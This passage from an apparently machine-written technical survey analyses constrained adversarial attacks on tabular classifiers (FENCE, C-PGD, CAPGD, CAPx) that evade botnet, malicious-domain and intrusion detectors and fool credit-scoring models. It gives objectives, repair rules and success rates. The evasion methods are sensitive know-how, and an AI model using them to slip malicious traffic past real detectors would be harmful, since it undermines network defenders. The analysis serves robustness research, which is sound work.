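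At 112,404 bytes, the added connection in this record is unusually large, since the training median is 415 bytes and 95% of the training values are at most 51,117. Chernikova and Oprea describe it as very little communication because the training average is 150,757, but a few enormous transfers inflate that average. If the other 11 connections are the same size, the attack sends about 1.35 megabytes in total. That is still easy for an attacker to send, but a simple check on transfer size might detect it.

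A second classifier took individual connections as input, with only three mutable features: packets sent, bytes sent and duration. At a distance of 2, FENCE succeeded on every input, while an attack that chose both the features and the size of the changes at random succeeded on 73%. This classifier was weaker even before the attacks, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the classifier with 756 features.

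### Evading a malicious-domain detector

The other main experiment used the 89-feature classifier of internet domains that the Carlini-Wagner attack had fooled with impossible vectors. The attacker could change 31 features, including byte counts, request counts and the age of the domain's registration. Chernikova and Oprea attacked the 412 malicious test domains that the classifier recognised. They compared the Projected attack with two random baselines:

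| Attack | Success at distance 20 |
|---|---|
| FENCE, Projected | 98.3% |
| Random features, changes based on the gradient | 91.7% |
| Random features, random changes | 57% |
| FENCE, Penalty | 79% |

Choosing features at random reduced the attack's success by only 6.6 percentage points, while also randomising the changes reduced it by another 34.7. On this dataset, the direction and size of each change therefore mattered more than which feature the attack chose. This doesn't hold for botnet traffic, where both baselines performed poorly, possibly because a random choice among 432 features rarely finds a useful port.

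FENCE also did slightly better than the unconstrained Carlini-Wagner attack at small distances. That attack can reach every vector that FENCE can, so FENCE's lead must come from a better search, not from any benefit of the constraints. The order of operations also matters, since running Carlini-Wagner first and applying the update functions afterwards succeeded for only 2 of the 412 domains.

The Penalty attack probably did worse because its objective discourages large changes. Chernikova and Oprea searched values of $c$ up to 1, so moving one unit farther from the original improves the objective only if it lowers the malicious logit by at least 1. At a budget of 5, the Penalty attack succeeded on 70% of inputs with an average distance of 2.76, while the Projected attack succeeded on 89% with an average of 3.20. The shorter average may reflect the Penalty attack's failure on the harder inputs.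 The Penalty attack did slightly better in the opposite direction, making the classifier label benign domains malicious, with 95% success against 92%.

A distance of 20 is large compared with the feature vectors in the training data, which have a median L2 norm of 4.52 and a 95th percentile of 10.4. At this distance, the Projected attack raised the bytes sent by 17,195 on average, although 95% of the training domains have a value of at most 120. Chernikova and Oprea call such changes unnoticeable because they are smaller than the standard deviation, but a few extreme values inflate it here too. The 89% success rate at a distance of 5 is better evidence that the classifier is fragile.

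### Class imbalance and transfer to other models

Real networks contact far more benign domains than malicious ones. To see how this affects the attack, Chernikova and Oprea trained versions of the classifier with 1, 5, 15, 25 or 50 benign domains for each malicious one. They then attacked 62 test domains that every version classified correctly. At a distance of 20, the Projected attack succeeded on all 62 against every version except the balanced one. At a fixed smaller distance, greater imbalance made the attack easier.

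One explanation FENCE offers is that a classifier trained mostly on benign domains leans towards "benign", the class the attacker wants. FENCE also suggests that weaker models are easier to attack, but this fits only the most imbalanced version. The AUC rose to 0.93 as the ratio of benign to malicious domains increased to 25, and fell to 0.83 only at 50. The training set also grew with the ratio, because each version used the same number of malicious domains.

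The next table shows how often examples made for one neural network, acting as a surrogate, also fooled other models trained on different data:

| Benign domains per malicious one | Attacked network | Larger network | Deeper network | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 57.6% | 42.3% | 40% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 73.6% | 58.6% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| 15 | 99% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 60.9% | 90.2% |
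| 25 | 100% | 51.4% | 45.3% | 47.6% | 68.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 97.1% | 98.2% | 94.8% |

Chernikova and Oprea write that examples transfer between networks with slightly lower success than a direct attack. This is accurate at an imbalance ratio of 50, but at lower ratios between 21% and 58% of the examples failed against the two other networks. Transfer success also drops for all four target models between ratios of 15 and 25, so it doesn't rise steadily with imbalance. The high rates at 50 may include some ordinary mistakes, because the paper doesn't report how often the target models labelled the unaltered domains benign.

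All these rates are for models with standard training. FENCE was much less successful against a model also trained on examples generated by FENCE.

### What feasibility by design covers

Chernikova and Oprea state that FENCE guarantees feasible examples by design. They call a vector feasible if some raw data could produce it, which is the stronger condition of realizability. But the update functions maintain only the dependencies that a programmer has coded within the families they defined.

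Some rules involve features from more than one family. In the domain data, the numbers of connections with each result code, such as "success" or "page not found", must add up to the total number of connections, but the total and the result-code counts belong to different families. By definition, FENCE can update families independently, so it could change the total alone and break the sum. To prevent this, the code for one family would have to update the other as well, or the two would have to form a single family.

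A coded rule can also be wrong. For a successful Penalty example, Chernikova and Oprea state that the average byte ratio per host equals total bytes received divided by total bytes sent, divided by the number of hosts. This works for one host, as in their example, but can fail for several. If one host receives 100 bytes and sends 10, and another receives 300 and sends 10, their ratios are 10 and 30. The average is 20, but the rule gives 10. An attack that enforced this rule would turn a correct vector into an impossible one.

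The example that they print for the Projected attack, at a distance of 10, raises other doubts:

| Feature | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts contacting the domain | 1 | 1 |
| Total bytes received | 32.32 | 43,653.50 |
| Total bytes sent | 2.0 | 2,702.62 |
| Average ratio of received to sent bytes | 16.15 | 16.15 |
| Registration age in days | 349 | 3,616 |

The ratio is consistent with the byte totals, but both totals rise about 1,350-fold while the number of connections is not among the features that changed. This conflicts with the stated assumption that the attacker adds events to the log without modifying existing ones, because new traffic should come with new connections.

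The totals also contain fractions of a byte. A gradient step can easily produce these because none of FENCE's dependency types requires counts or totals to be whole numbers. But the original record also has fractions, and its 2.0 bytes sent would be too few for any web request, so the column may use another unit. If the unit is the kilobyte, the fractions are harmless, but the attack needs about 44 megabytes of received data instead of 44 kilobytes.

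The registration age rises by almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that an attacker would have to register the domain and wait, and suggest making the feature immutable if that costs too much. The change may be unusual, since the average increase across 45 examples at a distance of 20 was 1.14 days. It still obeys all the rules in the program, none of which limits how long an attacker can wait.

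Nobody could check the adversarial examples for the domain data against raw logs, because the company had shared only the extracted features. FENCE returns connection records for the botnet data, but a plausible record doesn't prove that real traffic could produce it.

The approach also requires new code for each domain to define the objective, the families and their representatives, the update functions and the conversion to raw data. The basic functions for ranges, ratios and statistics are reusable, but deciding which features they apply to takes domain knowledge. In TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), Cordy, who worked with Simonetto on the constraint language, says that feature vectors are just numbers in any domain, but their constraints are specific to each domain. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduce this work by mining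 the constraints from data, at the risk of including false ones.

### A protocol that governs the other features

Around the same time, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) presented another attack in which one feature governs others. The paper calls a feature primary if its value limits the values other features can take. In network data, the primary feature is the protocol, which determines the possible services and connection flags. FENCE's representative feature, by contrast, is usually a quantity from which the attack recalculates other quantities.

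Sheatsley and colleagues learn these limits from the training data. They treat a protocol and a feature as compatible if at least one record combines them. NSL-KDD has 123 inputs after one-hot encoding. Of these, 112 are compatible with TCP, so the rules restrict TCP traffic very little. Only 27 are compatible with UDP and 29 with ICMP, a protocol for network status messages.

Their attack extends the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which repeatedly changes the feature with the most influence on the classification and tries to change as few features as possible. The original method moves all features in a direction fixed in advance, whereas the adaptive version can raise or lower each one. After each choice, the attack checks the protocol. For example, if it changes the file transfer service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP, it switches the protocol to TCP,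 sets any features incompatible with TCP to zero and considers only TCP-compatible features from then on. If a feature is compatible with several protocols, the attack keeps the current protocol where possible and otherwise switches to the most influential compatible one. These extra changes count towards the distance.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested the attack on NSL-KDD and on UNSW-NB15, a newer intrusion dataset with 48 features and nine types of attack. They report success rates above 95%, comparable with their results on images. For one NSL-KDD model, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of inputs in each class while changing an average of about 4.18 of the 123 inputs. The adversarial examples also fooled other neural networks trained on separate parts of the data 73% of the time on average.

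These models were easy to evade. Before any attack, the NSL-KDD model labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test records (39%) benign. The attack often switched the service to IRC, an old chat system, because most IRC records in the training data were benign. The high success rate is therefore partly due to accidental patterns in the dataset.

The rules were also weaker than FENCE's because they specified which values could occur with each protocol but didn't relate quantities to one another. Sheatsley and colleagues note that some features are inverses of others, such as the share of connections to the same service and the share to different services. Their attack can change one of these without changing the other, while FENCE could put both in a family with a linear rule.

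Changing the protocol or service may also stop a network attack from working, a risk that FENCE reduces by leaving the original traffic in place. Sheatsley and colleagues could not easily check whether an attack still worked, so they froze random sets of features, reasoning that these might include the ones the attack depends on. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original features, and was just under 50% with five. This shows that an attacker doesn't need to control most of the features, but not that the altered traffic would still do damage.

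They concluded from these results that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) disagreed after testing learned constraints that covered more than the protocol. Enforcing those constraints raised model accuracy by up to 34%.

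## How C-PGD puts constraint violations into the loss

With FENCE, a programmer must write an update function for each family of dependent features. C-PGD, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, works mainly from a list of constraints written in their constraint language. It turns each constraint into a penalty, subtracts the penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD maximises, and follows the gradient of the result.

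### Earlier attacks that reweighted the gradient

Several groups had already adapted image attacks by changing how far each feature moves. *Exploring data correlation between feature pairs for generating constraint-based adversarial examples* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines four relations between two features: strictly linear, approximately linear, a limit on their sum, and a product that must be zero. Its attack encodes these relations in a constraint matrix and multiplies the matrix element by element by the signs of the gradient. The attack succeeded 99% of the time against an intrusion-detection network. Nearly all the examples from an iterated fast gradient sign method broke the basic relations.

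A fixed multiplier suits a linear relation because one feature always changes by the same multiple of the other. For a loan, the multiplier between the amount borrowed and the instalment depends on two other columns, the interest rate and the term, so a relation between two features cannot express it. At 1% interest a month, each extra unit borrowed raises the instalment by 0.0332 over 36 months but by only 0.0222 over 60 months.

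Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, added weights to the Carlini-Wagner attack to reflect how hard each feature is to manipulate:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\odot w\|_2+c\,g(x+\delta\odot m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element and $g$ is small when the classifier returns the class that the attacker wants. Independent features have a weight $w$ of 1, features from which others are computed have 2, and features such as statistical summaries and packet timings have 3. The mask $m$ is zero for features that the attacker cannot control and for those that follow from other features. The attack reached success rates of up to 100% while changing fewer than 10% of the features by less than 0.2 on average.

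The weights steer the attack towards features that are easy to change, but they don't keep features consistent with each other. If the attack changes a feature with a weight of 2, any feature computed from it should change too, but the mask holds the computed feature at its old value. The higher weight discourages such mismatches without preventing them.

In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) instead changed the perturbation budget from $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ to $\|W\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, where $W$ is a matrix. They used the resulting examples for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. If $W$ is diagonal, each feature has its own limit, which can be larger for features that matter more to the prediction. $W$ can also come from the covariance of the data, which allows two features that usually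 rise together to change more in the same direction than in opposite directions.

This makes the examples more typical of the data, but a typical record can still be impossible. The matrix stretches the ball of allowed perturbations, but the stretched ball normally still extends in every direction, so it allows a loan's amount to rise slightly while its instalment stays the same. Like the other two methods, this one never measures how badly the current vector breaks a rule.

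### From a constraint to a penalty

C-PGD does measure this. In the following table, $p(\omega)$ is the penalty for constraint $\omega$, and $\tau$ is a tiny positive number that makes equal values count as a violation of a strict inequality:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $\psi_1=\psi_2$ | $\lvert\psi_1-\psi_2\rvert$ |
| $\psi_1\le\psi_2$ | The excess $\psi_1-\psi_2$ if it is positive, otherwise 0 |
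| $\psi_1<\psi_2$ | The same, but with $\tau$ added to the excess first |
| $f\in\{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_k\}$ | $\min_i\ \lvert f-\psi_i\rvert$ |
| $\omega_1\wedge\omega_2$ | $p(\omega_1)+p(\omega_2)$ |
| $\omega_1\vee\omega_2$ | $\min\big(p(\omega_1),\ p(\omega_2)\big)$ |

For $\ge$ and $>$, the two sides swap places. The constraint $\psi_1\neq\psi_2$ means $\psi_1<\psi_2$ or $\psi_1>\psi_2$, so its penalty follows from the rows for "less than" and "or".

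The absolute values are essential. Without them, a term of 30 months would have a penalty of −6 when compared with 36. C-PGD subtracts penalties from the loss, so shortening the term further would increase its objective.

Simonetto and colleagues work out the penalty for the credit rule that requires a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than accounts in total:

$$p(\omega)=\min\big(\lvert f_{\text{term}}-36\rvert,\ \lvert f_{\text{term}}-60\rvert\big)+\max\big(0,\ f_{\text{open}}-f_{\text{total}}\big).$$

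Suppose an attack produces a loan with a term of 45 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total. The term is 9 months from 36 and 15 months from 60, and the open accounts exceed the total by 2, so the penalty is $\min(9,15)+2=11$. Shortening the term by a month, removing an open account or adding one account to the total would each lower the penalty by 1.

### The objective and the update

C-PGD maximises the classifier's loss minus the sum of the penalties:

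$$L(x)=\ell(\theta,x,y)-\sum_{\omega}p(x,\omega).$$

Each iteration takes a step, projects the result onto the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and applies a repair operator $R$:

$$x^{k+1}=R\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{k}+\alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}))\big)\Big).$$

This update uses only the sign of the gradient, as in ordinary PGD. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues wrote it with the gradient itself, so the size of each component also affects the step.

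The 2021 design includes only constraints with convex penalties in the sum. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Such a function has no local minimum above its lowest value, so an attack that keeps reducing the penalty in small enough steps will approach that value. The penalties for linear equalities and inequalities are convex, and so are their sums.

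The penalty for the loan term isn't convex, because it is zero at 36 and 60 months but rises to 12 at 48 months. An attack that starts at 36 months would have to raise the term by 12 months, increasing the penalty along the way, before moving closer to 60 reduced it. Products and ratios of features also tend to give non-convex penalties. One example is the instalment formula, but its penalty is convex if the rate and term are fixed, because the instalment is then a constant multiple of the amount.

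A domain-specific repair operator handles the constraints not included in the sum by adjusting features directly. For example, it could set the loan term to whichever of 36 and 60 months is closer. If the bank rescales the term so that these two values become 0 and 1, switching between them moves the input an L2 distance of 1, five times the limit of 0.2 in the 2021 credit experiments. The repair would then have to restore the original term.

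When Simonetto and colleagues restated the loss in 2024, they summed over all the constraints and did not mention convexity. The difference matters for the credit data, where seven of the ten relationships between features are non-linear. With the convexity restriction, many of those relationships may be enforced only by the repair operator.

### Why equalities are hard

Suppose a rule requires $f_1=f_2$, and the attack has reached a point where $f_1$ is larger by 0.05. Ignore the classifier for now. The penalty $\lvert f_1-f_2\rvert$ falls if $f_1$ decreases or $f_2$ increases, so the attack does both. With a step of 0.1, each feature moves by 0.1 and the gap changes by 0.2:

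| Iteration | Gap $f_1-f_2$ | Change to $f_1$ | Change to $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | −0.15 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

After two iterations, the attack is back where it started, and it repeats this cycle as long as the step size stays the same. Using the gradient instead of its sign makes no difference here. The slope of an absolute value is 1 or −1 however small the gap is, so the step doesn't get shorter as the attack approaches the solution.

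Smaller steps reduce the oscillation. According to Simonetto and colleagues, the original implementation divides the run into seven main phases. The step starts at $\varepsilon/10$ and is divided by ten in each later phase, reaching $\varepsilon/10^7$ in the last. In the example, the step size limits how close to zero the gap can settle. By the last phase, the remaining error in the instalment could be well below a cent for a loan with a budget of 0.2.

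Whether that is good enough depends on how strictly a checker compares the two sides of the equation. Simonetto and colleagues state that optimisation alone does not reach exact equality. The schedule also leaves the attack barely able to move by the time its steps are small enough to satisfy an equation closely. With 1,000 iterations, all the phases after the second can together move a feature by only about 0.16 times the budget, so an attack that has reached a poor region by then is unlikely to leave it.

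An inequality is easier to satisfy because a whole region satisfies it, but its penalty has no effect until the attack crosses the boundary. Suppose a loan record lists 10 accounts, all open, and the classifier's gradient pushes the number of open accounts up. One step breaks the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts, the penalty then reverses the direction, and the next step restores the rule. If this continues, the result depends on whether the attack stops after an odd or an even number of steps. A solver that corrects the vector after PGD has finished avoids this dependence.

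### When the gradients disagree

Changing a feature to increase the classifier's loss often also increases a penalty, which C-PGD subtracts from that loss. Suppose that raising $f_1$ by one unit increases the classifier's loss by 0.4 and a penalty by 1. The combined slope is −0.6, so C-PGD lowers $f_1$ and reduces the violation. If the classifier's slope is 3 instead, the combined slope is 2, so C-PGD raises $f_1$ and increases the violation. The penalty's slope stays at 1 as the violation grows, so it may never outweigh the classifier's slope.

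A sign step uses only the sign of the combined slope, so a feature moves as far when the loss terms nearly cancel and leave a slope of 0.01 as it does when the slope is 100.

The balance between the classification loss and the penalties also tends to shift towards the loss as the attack succeeds, when the loss matters less. The usual classification loss is the cross-entropy, $\ell=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. In a two-class model, its gradient is proportional to $1-p_y$. When the classifier is 99% sure of the correct class, this factor is 0.01, so the penalties can easily dominate and the attack may hardly move towards misclassification. Once the attack has reduced $p_y$ to 10%, the example is already misclassified, but the factor is 0.9. The loss gradient is now up to 90 times larger and can push the example into violating the constraints.

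As a result, C-PGD can prefer an invalid example to one that meets all its goals. Compare two candidates, both within the budget, for a classifier that chooses the more probable class:

| Candidate | $p_y$ | Loss $\ell$ | Penalty | Objective $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently misclassified, breaks a constraint | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Narrowly misclassified, satisfies all constraints | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

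The upper row has the higher objective, even though only the lower row is a feasible adversarial example. The Carlini-Wagner function avoids this particular problem because it reaches zero once the classifier returns the target class, after which further confidence has no effect on it.

Penalties can also conflict. If one rule requires a feature to increase and two others require it to decrease, the feature usually decreases, even if the violations of those two rules are tiny. Conflicts are more likely when many constraints share features.

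### Features on different scales

C-PGD adds the penalties without weights, so a penalty's influence depends on its units. In the penalty of 11 above, one month adds as much as one account. Writing the instalment rule in cents instead of dollars would multiply its penalty by 100 without changing which loans satisfy the rule.

Even in the same units, equivalent formulas can give very different penalties. Suppose 87 packets carry 140,000 bytes, and the limit is 1,500 bytes per packet. If the constraint compares the average packet size with the limit, the penalty is about 109. If it compares the number of bytes with 1,500 times the number of packets, the penalty is 9,500, which is 87 times as large. Only the second penalty is convex, so rewriting a ratio in linear form to satisfy the convexity condition also changes the constraint's weight in the loss.

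Rescaling the classifier's inputs doesn't solve this if the attack still computes penalties in the original units. Suppose loan amounts span 40,000 and terms span 24 months. Increasing the rescaled amount by 1 then raises the required instalment in the running example by about 1,329, while increasing the rescaled term by 1 adds 24 months to the term. This makes the slope of the instalment penalty about 55 times that of the term penalty, and either could be far larger than the slope of the classifier's loss. Dividing each penalty by a typical value would make them more comparable, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each rule relative to misclassification.

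### Results on neural networks

Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD in 2021 on neural networks for credit scoring (LCLD) and botnet detection (CTU-13). The credit network is the one on which C-PGD had a valid success rate of 9.85%. If that rate, the misclassification rate and the constraint satisfaction rate all describe the same final example for each input, the remaining shares follow by subtraction:

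| | Misclassified | Classified correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the constraints | 9.85% | 51.83% | 61.68% |
| Breaks a constraint | 12.18% | 26.14% | 38.32% |
| Total | 22.03% | 77.97% | 100% |

The constraints held for 45% of the misclassified examples and 66% of those the classifier still recognised. 9.85% of all examples were both misclassified and met the constraints, more than a quarter below the 13.6% expected if the two outcomes were independent.

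This result is consistent with conflicting gradients but doesn't prove that they conflicted. The original loans satisfy all the constraints, so an attack that barely changes an input will usually leave it both valid and correctly classified. Inputs that the attack changes a lot are both more likely to be misclassified and more likely to violate a constraint. That alone could push the overlap below 13.6%, even if the two gradients never pointed in opposite directions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record the directions of both gradients during the attack and compare inputs that moved similar distances.

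The table also shows that constraints were only part of the problem. Even if every misclassified example had been valid, C-PGD's valid success rate would have been only 22.03%. Ordinary PGD, which has no penalties, did hardly better at misclassification, so the penalties barely reduced C-PGD's misclassification rate and gained it some valid examples. The gradient search itself kept the rate low, since MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples within the budget for nearly every input.

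Running C-PGD for longer raised the valid success rate only slightly, from 8.88% with fewer iterations than in the main experiment to 10.75% with more. Extra iterations allow more steps at each step size but don't change the objective, so an attack that has reached a compromise between the loss and the penalties tends to stay there.

On the botnet network, C-PGD produced no example that was both misclassified and valid. The number of constraints is one likely reason. If each of the 360 relationships held with 99% probability, independently of the others, all of them would hold for only 2.7% of the examples. The relationships share features, so they aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a small chance of violating each one can make most examples invalid.

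Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD again in 2024, on five newer network designs and four datasets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. It didn't lower robust accuracy in 11 of the 20 combinations, including all five networks for credit scoring and all five for botnet detection. The two largest drops were both for TabNet, from 93.4% to 88.5% on phishing addresses and from 79.7% to 76.0% on intensive-care data.

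The credit results are surprising because C-PGD reached 9.85% in 2021 under a smaller budget. The networks were different, so the comparison can't identify the cause, but it suggests that the earlier success depended on the particular model or settings. Simonetto and colleagues suspected several causes, including the fixed schedule of step sizes, and designed a successor to C-PGD to address them.

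### A separate weight for each constraint

Another way to improve a penalty attack is to increase the weight of any constraint that remains broken. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, do this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. For a single input, their attack, CAPx, uses the objective

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\lambda,\mu}\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_j\Big(\lambda_j\zeta_j+\tfrac12\rho_j\zeta_j^2\Big)+\mu\,\xi+\tfrac12\varrho\,\xi^2.$$

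Here $\zeta_j$ measures how far constraint $j$ exceeds its limit, and $\xi$ measures how far the example is from misclassification. Each has a lower bound, so its term stops affecting the gradient once the attack has met that condition by a sufficient margin. The attack therefore gains nothing by making the classifier more confident in the wrong class beyond that margin.

The squared term also reduces oscillation. In the earlier example, where the gap between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 0.05, the slope of the penalty $\tfrac12\rho(f_1-f_2)^2$ alone is proportional to the gap. With a weight $\rho$ of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each feature first moves by 0.005, so the gap shrinks to 0.04, then to 0.032, and so on towards zero.

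But the weight can't grow without limit. At $\rho=10$, the same step size turns a gap of 0.05 into −0.05 and back again, and above 10 the gap grows with each step. Nishad and colleagues warn that overly aggressive penalties can destabilise the search. They start each weight at 1, increase it at intervals only if the constraint is still broken, and cap it at a value such as 10,000. The multiplier $\lambda_j$ grows as violations persist, which helps enforce a constraint without a very large $\rho_j$.

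On LCLD with an L2 budget of 0.4, CAPx had a valid success rate of 45.2% after 300 iterations, compared with 19.4% for MoEvA2 and zero for PGD. With 625 iterations and a population ten times as large, MoEvA2 overtook CAPx, 69.4% to 56.6%, but each of its iterations took about two seconds on a processor, compared with a third of a second for CAPx. At these larger settings, the two attacks' success rates were within 1.2 percentage points of each other on each of the other four datasets. Two of those datasets, from water plants, had only linear constraints learned from the data, so they tested constraint handling much less than the LCLD loan data did.

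The experiments did not include C-PGD. The 45.2% on LCLD is far above C-PGD's 9.85%, but it was obtained with twice the budget and a different network. This result shows that a penalty-based gradient attack can find many valid examples on credit data, but not how much of the improvement comes from separate weights, squared penalties or the new treatment of misclassification.

Nishad and colleagues also searched for a universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every input. On LCLD, it succeeded for 2.9% of new loans, compared with 75.4% of inputs in a dataset of traffic from medical devices. The instalment formula may be one reason. If the attacker raises the loan amount by 500, the instalment must rise by 16.61 on a 36-month loan at 1% a month but by 11.12 on a 60-month loan at the same rate, so no single change to the instalment column is right for both loans.

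## How CAPGD adapts its steps and repairs each iterate

CAPGD, short for Constrained Adaptive PGD, keeps C-PGD's objective, which is the classifier's loss minus the constraint penalties, but searches for its maximum differently. In their 2024 attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues present it as a response to four suspected weaknesses of C-PGD:

- The step size shrinks on a fixed schedule.
- The attack ignores whether the objective is improving.
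- It doesn't check the constraints between iterations, so it can get stuck among invalid inputs.
- It always starts from the original input, although gradient attacks often benefit from a random start.

### A step size that responds to progress

The new step-size rule comes from Auto-PGD, an attack on image classifiers that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They designed the attack so that the user chooses only the number of iterations.

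The step starts at $2\varepsilon$, the diameter of the allowed ball, so a single step can cross the whole ball. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, the attack halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best objective value found so far has not improved since then.

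If $w_{j-1}$ and $w_j$ are consecutive checkpoints and $L$ is the objective, condition 1 is

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j-1}\mathbf{1}\big[L(x^{i+1})>L(x^{i})\big]<\rho\,(w_j-w_{j-1}),\qquad \rho=0.75.$$

The sum counts the successful steps. The wording in the CAPGD paper reverses this condition, as if success led to halving the step size, but its formula matches Croce and Hein's. Condition 2 detects cycles. For example, three small gains followed by one large drop can satisfy the 75% requirement even though the attack makes no net progress.

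Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD for ten iterations. The published formula places the checkpoints after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. No interval is longer than three steps, so a single failed step is enough to halve the step size. Even if the attack halves it at all six checkpoints, the step size never falls below $\varepsilon/32$.

In a ten-iteration run, each phase of C-PGD's schedule lasts one iteration, so the step size falls tenfold every time, from $\varepsilon/10$ to $\varepsilon/100$ and so on. If the implementation scales each gradient to length 1, as is usual with an L2 budget, the ten steps together cover only 11% of the budget. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, C-PGD ran for 1,000 iterations, enough for about 140 steps of $\varepsilon/10$.

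CAPGD also returns the best point it finds. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* points out that C-PGD instead returns the last point, even if an earlier one was better. But CAPGD's "best" point is the one with the highest objective, so CAPGD, like C-PGD, can still return an invalid example after finding a valid one. Croce and Hein also restart from the best point whenever they halve the step size. CAPGD's published algorithm omits this restart, so it may take its small steps near a poor point.

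Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss, because its gradient almost vanishes when a classifier is very confident. Their loss uses the third-highest logit, so it can't be used on the tabular tasks here, which have only two classes. TabularBench, the code library that includes CAPGD, uses cross-entropy by default.

### Momentum and a second starting point

CAPGD computes an ordinary gradient step and then mixes it with the previous move:

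$$z^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k+\eta_k\nabla L(x^k)\big),$$

$$x^{k+1}=R\Big(\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k+\alpha(z^{k+1}-x^k)+(1-\alpha)(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection onto the budget, $R$ is the repair operator and $\alpha=0.75$. Each move is three quarters of the new step plus a quarter of the previous move, a technique called momentum. When the new step and the previous move are equally long, the resulting move keeps that length if they point in the same direction and is half as long if they point in opposite directions.

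Momentum and step-size halving help CAPGD handle equality constraints. When C-PGD tries to satisfy $f_1=f_2$, both features can jump back and forth by 0.1 indefinitely. With momentum, the first jump back is only 0.05. The oscillation continues, but halving the step size reduces it over time.

CAPGD runs once from the original input, which satisfies every constraint, and once from a random point within the budget, which usually breaks several. The random start may still succeed if the first run gets stuck in a region with only invalid examples.

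### Repairing equations

The repair operator handles constraints of the form $f=\psi$, where $f$ is a single feature. If such a constraint doesn't hold, the operator computes $\psi$ from the current values of the other features and sets $f$ to the result.

The loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose a gradient step raises the amount to 10,500 and lowers the instalment to 320. The repair operator replaces the 320 with 348.75, the instalment that the annuity formula gives for the new amount. If the lower instalment was helping to fool the classifier, the attack loses that advantage, because it can change the instalment only through the amount, rate and term.

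This repair resembles FENCE's family update, but it takes the calculation from the constraint, so nobody has to write an update function. The repair has several limits.

The repair operator ignores inequalities. Simonetto and colleagues described it in a preprint as projecting examples back into the valid data space. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which uses CAPGD against a newer kind of tabular model, describes it similarly. The conference version of the CAPGD paper states more carefully that the operator preserves bounds, types and immutable features but doesn't guarantee the other relationships.

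It also ignores equations with a sum on the left, such as $f_1+f_2=f_3+f_4$, so how a rule is written matters. For example, the published algorithm skips the annuity formula if it appears as a 36-month version and a 60-month version joined by "or".

The order of the equations matters too, because the operator goes through them only once. For example, if it computes the ratio of instalment to income before it recomputes the instalment, the ratio will use the old instalment.

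A repaired value can conflict with a bound. If the new instalment is higher than any in the training set, the record can satisfy both the equation and the bound only if the loan is smaller. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can produce invalid examples at large budgets.

### Repair against the budget

CAPGD projects each iterate onto the perturbation budget, then repairs it to satisfy the constraint equations. Simonetto and colleagues have published C-PGD with both orders. In their 2021 update rule, the projection comes last, while in their later papers, the repair comes last. Only the condition enforced last is guaranteed, because projection can break the constraint equations and repair can push the example outside the budget.

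Suppose loan amounts span 40,000, instalments span 1,500 and the L2 budget is 0.5. An attack that raises the amount from 10,000 to 30,000 uses the whole budget. The repair then sets the instalment to 996.43, which increases the distance from the original example to 0.67. If we ignore the next gradient step, the next projection shrinks both changes to 75% of their size, leaving an amount of about 24,972 and an instalment of about 829.

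The equation still holds after this projection. With a fixed rate and term, the instalment is proportional to the amount, so shrinking both changes by the same factor preserves the relationship. An L2 projection preserves any linear equation that the original satisfies, but not a non-linear one. The credit data, for example, has a feature for records per month, which equals the number of records divided by the number of months:

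| | Records | Months | Records per month | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After the attack and repair | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After projection halfway back | 6 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Another repair would lower the ratio to 0.20. This is closer to the ratio's original value, so the change stays within the budget, but a repair that moved the ratio away from that value could exceed the budget again.

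If a repair pushes an example over the budget during the attack, the next projection corrects it. No projection follows the last repair, and an example that exceeds the budget at that point counts as a failure. TabularBench's `eps_margin` setting, 0.05 by default, may be meant to keep some of the budget in reserve.

### Comparison with C-PGD and LowProFool

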